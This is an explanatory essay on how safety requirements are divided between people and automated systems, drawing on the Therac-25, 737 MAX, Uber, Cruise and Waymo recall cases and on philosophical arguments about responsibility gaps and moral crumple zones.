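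It therefore makes more sense to treat braking and acceleration differently than to apply one rule to all commands. Either the person or the software could brake, but both would face limits on acceleration. Pressing the accelerator could cancel the software's braking and restore normal driving, but the driver could need to take a second deliberate action to go far above the speed limit towards the end of a road. At the 6 metres per second squared used earlier, a car needs about 82 metres to brake from 70 mph, more than five times as far as from 30 mph. Drivers should be able to lift the cap, because it would sometimes rely on a wrong map or hold back someone with a good reason to hurry. Nobody yet knows whether it would have saved the woman in Katy.

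The 737 MAX suggests that final authority is of little use unless the person can also recognise when to use it and has the strength and time to act afterwards. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the stabiliser from automatically pushing the nose down by pulling the column back, without diagnosing the fault. Boeing bypassed this response for MCAS. The pilots kept formal authority through the cutout switches, but had to recognise the problem before they would know to use them. After the Ethiopian crew used the switches, they could not turn the manual trim wheel.

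### What the cases share

In four of the cases, a team assigned a requirement to one part of the system because of an assumption about another part, and had not tested that assumption in realistic conditions.

| Case | False assumption | What could have exposed it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The software keeps the beam and turntable consistent | Tripped fuses on a Therac-20 with the same fault |
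| 737 MAX | Pilots will counter a false command within four seconds | A test pilot's response of more than ten seconds |
| Uber | The operator is watching the road | Video from inside the cars |
| Cruise | The software can tell what the car has hit, and where that person is | Staged collisions in which a dummy ends up under the car |

The Katy accident may not belong with the others. If the driver pressed the pedal on purpose, the design gave him control as intended, and the dispute is about whether it should have.

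Three of the companies had also removed a second safeguard without strengthening the one that remained. AECL left out hardware interlocks, Boeing dropped the acceleration condition, and Uber removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking. Each change had a practical reason, such as better handling or fewer conflicts between radars. The remaining safeguard then had to meet more of the safety requirement, but none of the companies demanded stronger evidence that it could.

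In three of these accidents, the people given a larger share of the safety requirements had poor information. The Therac-25 operator saw a lower dose than the machine delivered, the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, and the Uber operator's first alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The Cruise vehicle had nobody on board to take over, but its collision software had equally poor information, so removing the human fallback does not remove the underlying problem.

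### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes it easy to pick out the decisive warning. Before the crash, a test pilot's slow response was one result among many. Knowing the outcome also affects the remedies people propose. Uber reported that a later version of its software would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. Its engineers already knew which case they had to solve, so this is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

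The quality of the evidence varies too. The NTSB had complete sensor data for Tempe. Cruise paid for the main technical account of its own crash. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so she and Turner worked from lawsuits and government files. They had only partial information about how AECL developed the software, and warn that their analysis may omit some factors. Official investigators disagreed about the cause of the faulty reading on Flight 302. Ethiopia's final report attributed it to electrical defects in the aircraft, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the vane.

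Selection bias is a larger problem, because investigators mostly study accidents that killed someone or attracted attention. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the medical regulator learned of fewer than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Famous accidents can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible, but not that it is the most common or most important to prevent.

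Accident reports also don't include a count of the times an allocation worked. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty vane. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, only this one responded as Boeing had assumed, and investigators examined its flight closely only because the aircraft crashed the next day. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but the NTSB's report does not include how often an operator there braked in time for someone the software had misjudged.

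## Records of deployed driverless fleets

Companies that run driverless fleets have records of accidents and of trips on which a car broke a rule but hurt nobody. Some of these records reach regulators, police and schools. They can expose a badly allocated requirement before anyone is hurt. One of the fullest public records concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and the rule on stopping for school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and stay stopped until it has finished loading.

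### Two rules in conflict

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

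Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems in December 2025 and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software of a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

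The rule against blocking a bus makes sense when a city bus is pulling away from the kerb, but the software wrongly ranked it above the duty to stay stopped. Earlier versions of Waymo's software had the same rule, but according to the company, the behaviour appeared only after the August release. The older predictions had apparently kept the two rules from conflicting. Anyone who changed the prediction software therefore also changed how the car met a safety requirement, perhaps without knowing it. A contract between components, like those described earlier for monitors, could have recorded this dependence.

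Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, soon after the company deployed the release widely. Engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, all the affected cars received a corrected version that ranked staying stopped above getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered more than 12 million miles between the first known case and the start of the corrected version's rollout.

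### The assistant's answer

The corrected ranking did not prevent the next well-documented violation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on the clear morning of 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus.

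The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. After another car passed the bus, the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

This time the planner kept the car stationary, as the rule required. Responsibility for meeting the requirement then passed to a human assistant, who had to answer a factual question about the bus's signals, and the answer determined whether the car would move. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain the assistant's mistake. The passing cars may have made the signals seem inactive, the picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have selected the wrong answer.

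The weight the answer deserves depends on the car's own evidence. Suppose assistants wrongly answer "No" for 2 percent of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98 percent of buses without them. If the car's software estimates a 60 percent chance of active signals, a "No" lowers that to about 3 percent. If the initial estimate is 95 percent, the same answer lowers it only to 28 percent.

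Even 3 percent is a high risk to take to save a short wait. A safer design would keep the car stopped until both the assistant and the car's own cameras indicated that the signals were off. The car would sometimes wait behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm, but a second assistant could handle those cases.

### Whether the fix worked

By 24 November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so. According to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025), the district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 in January and reported nine violations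 in Atlanta since May 2025. The August release cannot explain any Atlanta violations that happened before it.

NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, on 6 November 2026. The agency will examine 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB's investigation was still open in November.

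The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If Waymo cars had passed 12 stopped buses in those two months and 13 in the next seven, most incidents would have followed the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds. To judge the fix, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. They also need to separate the incidents by cause, because the wrong ranking of rules doesn't explain what happened on 12 January.

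### Remote assistance at seven companies

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, summarises their replies. Assistants interpret a confusing scene, or approve or suggest a manoeuvre, when the vehicle is stuck or its software has low confidence about how to proceed. They generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, except at Tesla, whose staff can also drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

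The companies' figures for one-way delays between vehicle and assistant varied widely.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back to the vehicle | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not reported |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 from overseas | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 milliseconds |
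| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no such threshold for remote assistance. The tasks differ because a stationary car can wait for advice. Several companies said that their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. Markey's office objects that a vehicle might need help to reach that condition.

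About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas. They must hold a local driving licence but do not need a US one. The senator's office regards this as a serious risk because road rules differ between countries. It also criticises the longer delay from overseas, while Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance.

The January school-bus incident, which the office cites, gives little support to its concerns about licences and delays. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo accepts foreign licences for its overseas staff. The bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly have changed what the assistant saw. The office's other question, why the car followed bad advice, is harder to answer.

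All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can estimate how much of the safety requirement the assistants carry. Suppose assistants give dangerous advice once in 1,000 requests and a fleet drives two million miles a week. The assistants would give dangerous advice 20 times a week if there were one request every 100 miles, but only about once every five weeks if there were one every 10,000 miles.

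### Which advice a car can reject

Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote more cautiously that its system can reject suggestions when it considers this appropriate.

This protection works best when the car has good sensor evidence. If an assistant tells the car to pull forward and its laser scanner detects a person in front of the bumper, the software can reject the instruction. But a car usually requests help because its software can't resolve the situation. If it can't tell whether a bus's signals are on, for example, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about them.

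Waymo similarly argues in its recall filing that the sensors and software for detecting people remained fully functional while the cars passed school buses. Those systems would protect a child in plain view, but collision avoidance can't replace the duty to stay stopped, which exists partly because a bus can hide a child until the last moment. The shuttle described at the start, for example, needs about 5.6 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, so it could not avoid a child who stepped out 3 metres ahead.

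According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Austin school district described one car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road. Waymo said the problem had caused no injuries.

### Flooded roads

Waymo's flooding recall shows how a company can move a requirement after deployment without changing the driving software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,791 systems because its cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

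The detector had found the hazard, so the obvious remedy was to make the planner stop the car for it. Until that was ready, Waymo used maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This effectively narrowed the operational design domain, and it moved much of the requirement from the planner to the people and systems that forecast floods and restrict the service.

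A month later, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory, Waymo told the city's newspaper (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company said such alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer a question about flooding that a weather forecast could not predict, such as from a burst water main.

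NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) shows that Waymo had not yet supplied a permanent remedy when the agency acknowledged the recall on 11 May. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company suspended service after an empty car drove onto a flooded road on 20 May. By 25 May the suspension covered six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

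One passenger told AJC that her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park, and that a customer service agent had to reverse it manually. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest manoeuvres but cannot drive the cars remotely. Both accounts may describe the same event, since a passenger can't easily tell whether a car is following a suggestion to reverse or being driven remotely. Either way, the car had selected a flooded place for its safe stop, so a requirement to avoid deep water has to cover the places where a car may stop as well as its route.

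### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo may have had another problem with how its software ranked rules on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise construction zones, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

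Waymo updated the software to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also improved its advance information on planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, but that they entered closed lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

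California banned Waymo from its freeways, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited the repeated incursions and an attempt by one car to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, withdrew from freeways nationwide. A separate recall covered cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected in software.

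A ban on freeways is easier to enforce than a ban on flooded roads. Freeways are fixed and appear on the car's map, so the route planner can exclude them before the trip begins, but water can appear on any low-lying road during the trip. However, a freeway ban moves trips to streets with more pedestrians and junctions.

### A car without pedals

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The cars have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors, so a passenger can't take over by conventional means. The software, actuators and any remote staff therefore have to deal with every failure.

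Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards. Many vehicle standards were written with a human driver in mind, so it matters which ones Tesla counted as applicable. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles on the day service began. The audit will examine the technical data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

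The audit is not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong. A car without a brake pedal doesn't need a rule about the pedal's position, but the pedal also let the driver stop the car when the software failed. A manufacturer that removes it has to show which part now stops the car in that case. The requirement could pass, for example, to redundant brakes of the kind described earlier.

### Crash rates and their denominators

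Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92 percent. Neither article gives the miles or the number of crashes behind these figures. According to NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, it would have passed 200 million by September 2026.

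More miles make such a claim more precise. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes in 100 million comparable miles, and the driverless fleet had one. The reduction is 95 percent, but with so few crashes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 percent to more than 99 percent. Even 72 percent would be a large improvement. The comparison also requires similar streets, speeds and definitions of a serious crash, so a fleet that no longer drives on freeways needs a benchmark that excludes freeway miles.

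Waymo's cars also drove their first 100 million miles before the August 2025 release, so that record includes no driving with the software that made cars drive past school buses.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate even when a safety requirement is badly allocated, because most violations hurt nobody. The following example assumes that a car meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, that driverless cars illegally pass one in 100 of these buses and human drivers one in 1,000, and that one violation in 200 seriously injures a child. It also assumes that driverless cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes of other kinds than human drivers.

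| In 200 million miles | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Other serious crashes | 40 | 2 |
| Stopped school buses passed | 20 | 200 |
| Children seriously injured as a result | 0.1 | 1 |

The driverless cars are ten times worse than human drivers around school buses but still have about 92 percent fewer serious crashes in total. At two million miles a week, the bus problem would take almost two years on average to cause one serious injury, but records of violations would reveal it in the first few weeks. Companies and regulators need to count broken rules as well as crashes, and to divide the number of times each rule was broken by the number of times it applied.

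### Koopman's criticism

The factor of ten in this example comes from *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, where Philip Koopman makes a rough estimate that Waymo's record of school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Koopman has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years and identified a gap in the RSS distance formula. He also criticises Waymo for two failed fixes and for refusing the Austin district's request to stop operating when students travel to and from school. He argues that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles did not predict it, and if it was old, Waymo either missed it or failed to act.

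Waymo has publicly taken the opposite view. In December 2025 it said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In November 2026 it reported significant improvements and no citations since March. These claims concern the updated software, while Koopman's estimate covers the record up to early 2026, so both could be right.

Neither side reports how many stopped buses the driverless cars and human drivers encountered. Five human drivers passed the bus in the January incident, but nobody reported how many others stopped. Cameras on Austin's buses record violations by both driverless cars and human drivers, so the district is a good place to compare them. Koopman notes that the cameras are the main reason so many reports come from Austin, so a city with few reports may have fewer cameras.

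Koopman wants clear criteria for when a company must suspend operations, possibly through a points system like the one for human drivers. Regulators could then exclude a situation from the operational design domain after repeated violations. A reader of his post objected that driverless cars might be less safe in a few rare situations but still prevent many deaths and injuries overall.

The objection has some force against a broad suspension. Suppose the fleet in the table stops running during school travel times and human drivers make those trips instead. This removes a tenth of the fleet's miles and all its encounters with school buses, but the expected number of serious crashes rises from about 3 to about 6, because human drivers have more crashes of other kinds. Koopman also suggests narrower measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route cars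 away from school buses. These would keep most of the benefit, although a safety driver would face the vigilance problem described earlier, and rerouting would work only if the tracking data were up to date.

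## Arguments about responsibility when no part owns the outcome

Fleet records can show how often driverless cars break a rule, but not who deserves blame when one hurts somebody. For an ordinary product, people usually settle this by asking whether it behaved as it should. If a lit candle burns down a house, they blame whoever was using it, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. Matthias (2004) used this example in *The responsibility gap* in arguing that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame.

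### The argument from knowledge and control

The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A maker normally passes control to the user through the instructions, which describe what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so the maker can't predict what it will do and the instructions can't describe it.
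4. Neither the maker nor the user then has enough knowledge and control to be responsible for a particular thing the machine does.
5. The machine can't be responsible in their place.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult terrain. Suppose it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can argue that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on pictures it had collected on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which the usual ways of assigning responsibility are unjust.

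He doesn't defend the fifth step, because he treats the gap as a question about people. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) defend it in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They argue that an AI system is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They think a company can have duties and deserve blame because it consists of people who can choose.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. A shuttle's pedestrian detector usually stops learning before the shuttle carries passengers, so the company can test the exact version it will run. The company can't predict every output, but it can estimate how often the detector fails in the conditions it tested. It also decides whether to put the shuttle on the road.

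Matthias rejects error rates as an answer. He points out that even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best, a particular lift may still leave someone stranded. This is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing when the harm will come. A driver who habitually runs red lights is responsible for hitting a cyclist, even though he didn't know at which junction it would happen.

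### Many hands

The problem of many hands, introduced by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, is an older problem that can look the same from outside. So many people in a large organisation contribute to an outcome that it is hard to establish who is responsible for it. As Ryan and colleagues note, he later used the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf oil spill of 2010 as examples, and observed that some people unfairly escape blame in such cases while others are unfairly blamed.

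The two problems differ in what investigators would find if they had a complete record of what everyone at a company knew and did. With many hands, they would find several people who each did something slightly wrong, but whose shares of the responsibility were too small or too tangled to single anyone out. In Matthias's case, they would find that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Thompson's remedies, which include extra bodies with oversight duties, help when responsibility is spread across many people. They would not have helped with the Mars rover, because an overseer could not have foreseen the hole any better than the programmer.

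Real cases often mix the two. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a car with a human driver, an automated system from the manufacturer, digital systems from a second company, machine learning from a third, and data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, manage the traffic and license the drivers. After a crash, each party might truthfully say that it could not have predicted the crash because it knew only part of the design. But someone with all their information might have predicted it. In that case, the ignorance is partly a result of how the companies divided the work, which they could have done differently.

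### From a gap in the specification to a gap in responsibility

Engineers meet the problem earlier, when they specify what the system should do. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, start from the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. They say the gap arises because the surroundings are too varied to describe in full, the system itself is hard to predict, and the system takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement.

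One of their driving examples is a solid line in the middle of the road. The law forbids crossing it, but human drivers cross it when an obstacle blocks their lane. The designers probably want the shuttle to do the same when it is safe, but it is very hard to write a rule for when crossing is safe.

One medical example is AI Clinician, experimental software that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The software uses 48 recorded variables to place each patient in one of 750 states. Some fluid losses can't be recorded electronically, so it might recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is already waterlogged. The recommendation would meet the software's specification but not serve the purpose of curing the patient.

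According to Burton and colleagues, the same three causes lead to a responsibility gap. The developers helped cause the bad recommendation, but they did not intend it and could not foresee it, so they lacked the control and knowledge that blame requires. A liability gap can follow, in which the injured person bears the loss. Under English law, a hospital has to pay for the negligence of a doctor it employs. Software can't be negligent in law, so a patient it harms needs another ground for a claim.

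The semantic gap also weakens the safety case. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) warn that it leads to inadequate criteria for acceptable safety. A team could then show that the shuttle meets every criterion without showing that it is safe.

As a partial remedy, Burton and colleagues adapt the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A team of engineers, legal experts and people who know the roads well would judge borderline cases, such as whether the shuttle may cross the line to pass a parked van. They would compare each judgement with their moral principles and with what is technically possible, and revise whichever seemed less secure until all were consistent. Because the developers would then have decided the case deliberately, they would be more responsible for the result. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover harm that stems from events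 after the design stage. It also can't settle a case that nobody on the team thought to raise.

An incomplete specification is a weaker reason to conclude that nobody is responsible than it seems. Burton and colleagues accept that negligent ignorance is no excuse, and a team that knows its specification is incomplete may owe it to the public to restrict the service, test for longer, or leave a person in charge of the decisions it could not specify. Only harm that would have happened despite such precautions falls into the responsibility gap. The amount of such harm may still be large, since Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, find that assurance for these systems does not yet match that for conventional safety-critical systems.

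### Four gaps and a proposed remedy

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people in this debate use "responsibility" for at least four things, and that each can be missing for different reasons.

| Form of responsibility | What it requires | How a shuttle company or city could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have foreseen or prevented the collision |
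| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | The supervisor can't tell the injured person why the shuttle moved |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The city approved the route on the basis of a company's confidential tests |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The developers assume that safety is another team's job |

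Active responsibility is the closest of these to allocating safety requirements, because it concerns what people do before anyone gets hurt.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the injured person but provide no explanation, and software that can display its reasoning might help investigators after a crash without helping anyone prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that someone can be to blame even when the software's behaviour can't be explained. For example, a manager is culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

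Their remedy is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. In the version they adopt, it has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The whole system, including its people and organisations, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** For each relevant action, at least one person involved in design or use understands what the system can and can't do. She must also recognise that she may have to answer for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

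Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls. A driverless car may be under meaningful human control without any supervisor if it has a dedicated lane and signs it can read. Adding a supervisor may not provide that control if they can brake but get no useful warning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to the Uber crash, where the legal process concentrated on the operator because she could have stopped the car. They would also assign some of the culpability to Uber, which chose to test unfinished software on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

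Tracing is the more practical condition, because before deployment a company can name the person responsible and check whether she has the knowledge, time and authority that the role needs. But a company could satisfy it only on paper, for example by appointing a safety officer who has no power to stop a release. Tracking is harder to test. Passengers want to arrive on time and pedestrians want the shuttle to brake early, and the condition doesn't specify whose reasons should take priority. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their proposal as a sketch and leave the question of how far it closes the gaps to later work.

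### Blame that falls on the nearest person

After a serious accident, the public seldom accepts that nobody is to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over what happened. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead.

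One of Elish's two main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots.

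Elish observes that certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met this standard, so when the plane crashed, the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. In effect, the allocation of requirements had determined before takeoff that the pilots would be blamed. A driver is in the same position when her car hands her control with the required warning.

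The other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left, and the indirect one they used was misleading. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

The Therac-25 operators, by contrast, largely escaped blame. The public learned of the overdoses almost two years after the first one, and by then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

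Cases chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how common the pattern is, and experiments on how people assign blame test the idea more directly. Elish accepts that the operators in both main cases made mistakes, but argues that they received more blame than their control over events justified. That argument depends on a judgement about how much control they had.

The "liability sink" described earlier, in which an operator absorbs blame for a system's outputs, is related but can arise without publicity. A doctor may have to answer for the result if she follows a bad recommendation from AI Clinician or overrules a good one. She can protect herself by working out every treatment independently, but Burton and colleagues point out that this makes the software much less useful.

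A responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, can lead to the opposite problem, a crumple zone, where the blame falls on someone who doesn't deserve it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

### Whether the gap is real, new or bad

Many philosophers are less worried about responsibility gaps. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes sceptics, who doubt that these gaps exist, from people who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern.

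In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. On a view like this, existing duties cover most of the harm. A manufacturer has to test its product, warn users about its limits, and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Even Matthias concedes in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings.

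The Therac-25, 737 MAX, Uber and Cruise accidents described earlier support the sceptics, because each company could have discovered its false assumption beforehand.

The best reply is that a duty to take reasonable care gives little guidance until someone can specify what counts as reasonable. Ryan and colleagues note that engineers have reached only limited agreement on good practice for safe machine learning. A company that did roughly what its competitors did can therefore plausibly argue that it did enough. This reply is convincing for now, but it will become less so as technical standards for learned components mature.

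Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, agree that AI may create gaps in culpability but deny that these gaps are new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as technology allows.

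Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Builders have established standards of care for bridges, but regulators and courts are still working out standards for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to letting engineers set the threshold, and point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. This is a good reply to the claim that there is nothing to worry about, but it doesn't show that the problem is new. They themselves accept that bureaucracies and corporations produced similar gaps in responsibility long before machine learning.

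Other philosophers think some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) sees an advantage in letting people hand choices to machines when every option sacrifices something important. According to Ryan and colleagues, Munch and colleagues add that a gap can protect individuals from unfair blame.

Ryan and colleagues answer that the purpose of clarifying responsibility is to keep people out of positions where they could be unfairly blamed, and to learn from mistakes. They favour a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear. Using a machine also probably does not remove the choice. Uber's engineers made a choice well before the crash, when they built in the one-second braking delay.

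The case for welcoming gaps is therefore much stronger for culpability than for accountability. A hospital might reasonably decide that nobody deserves blame for a rare error no one could have foreseen, but the patient would still be owed an explanation.

### Writing down who owes what

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word in several senses. Porter and colleagues start with the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and distinguish four meanings:

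- **Causal responsibility:** A contributed to O. More exactly, A was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring O about.
- **Role responsibility:** A had a task, or a moral or legal duty, concerning O.
- **Legal liability:** A may face a legal sanction for O, such as having to pay compensation.
- **Moral responsibility:** O was A's own doing, or A deserves a moral sanction such as blame.

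Software can be responsible only in the sense that it caused an outcome or was assigned a task, so saying "the detector was responsible for finding the pedestrian" leaves open who deserves blame when the detector fails.

Porter and colleagues also propose four tests for whether a role is fair. It should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. Expecting a driver to take over instantly fails the achievability test. An engineer who must meet a deadline and also ensure the product is safe may face conflicting duties. The guides in the Tokyo collision had a clear enough task but lacked the support to carry it out.

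Ryan and colleagues turn these ideas into diagrams that show who holds each safety task, what resources it needs and how the tasks depend on one another. Reviewers check each part of the diagram against prompts adapted from older methods for analysing human operators. For example, a task might be unassigned, duplicated, never communicated or done too late. The researchers applied the method to the Uber crash in retrospect, and used it to look for problems in advance in software that predicts what other conditions patients with type 2 diabetes may develop. A company can include the diagrams in its safety case, where they may also protect an engineer who did her task diligently.

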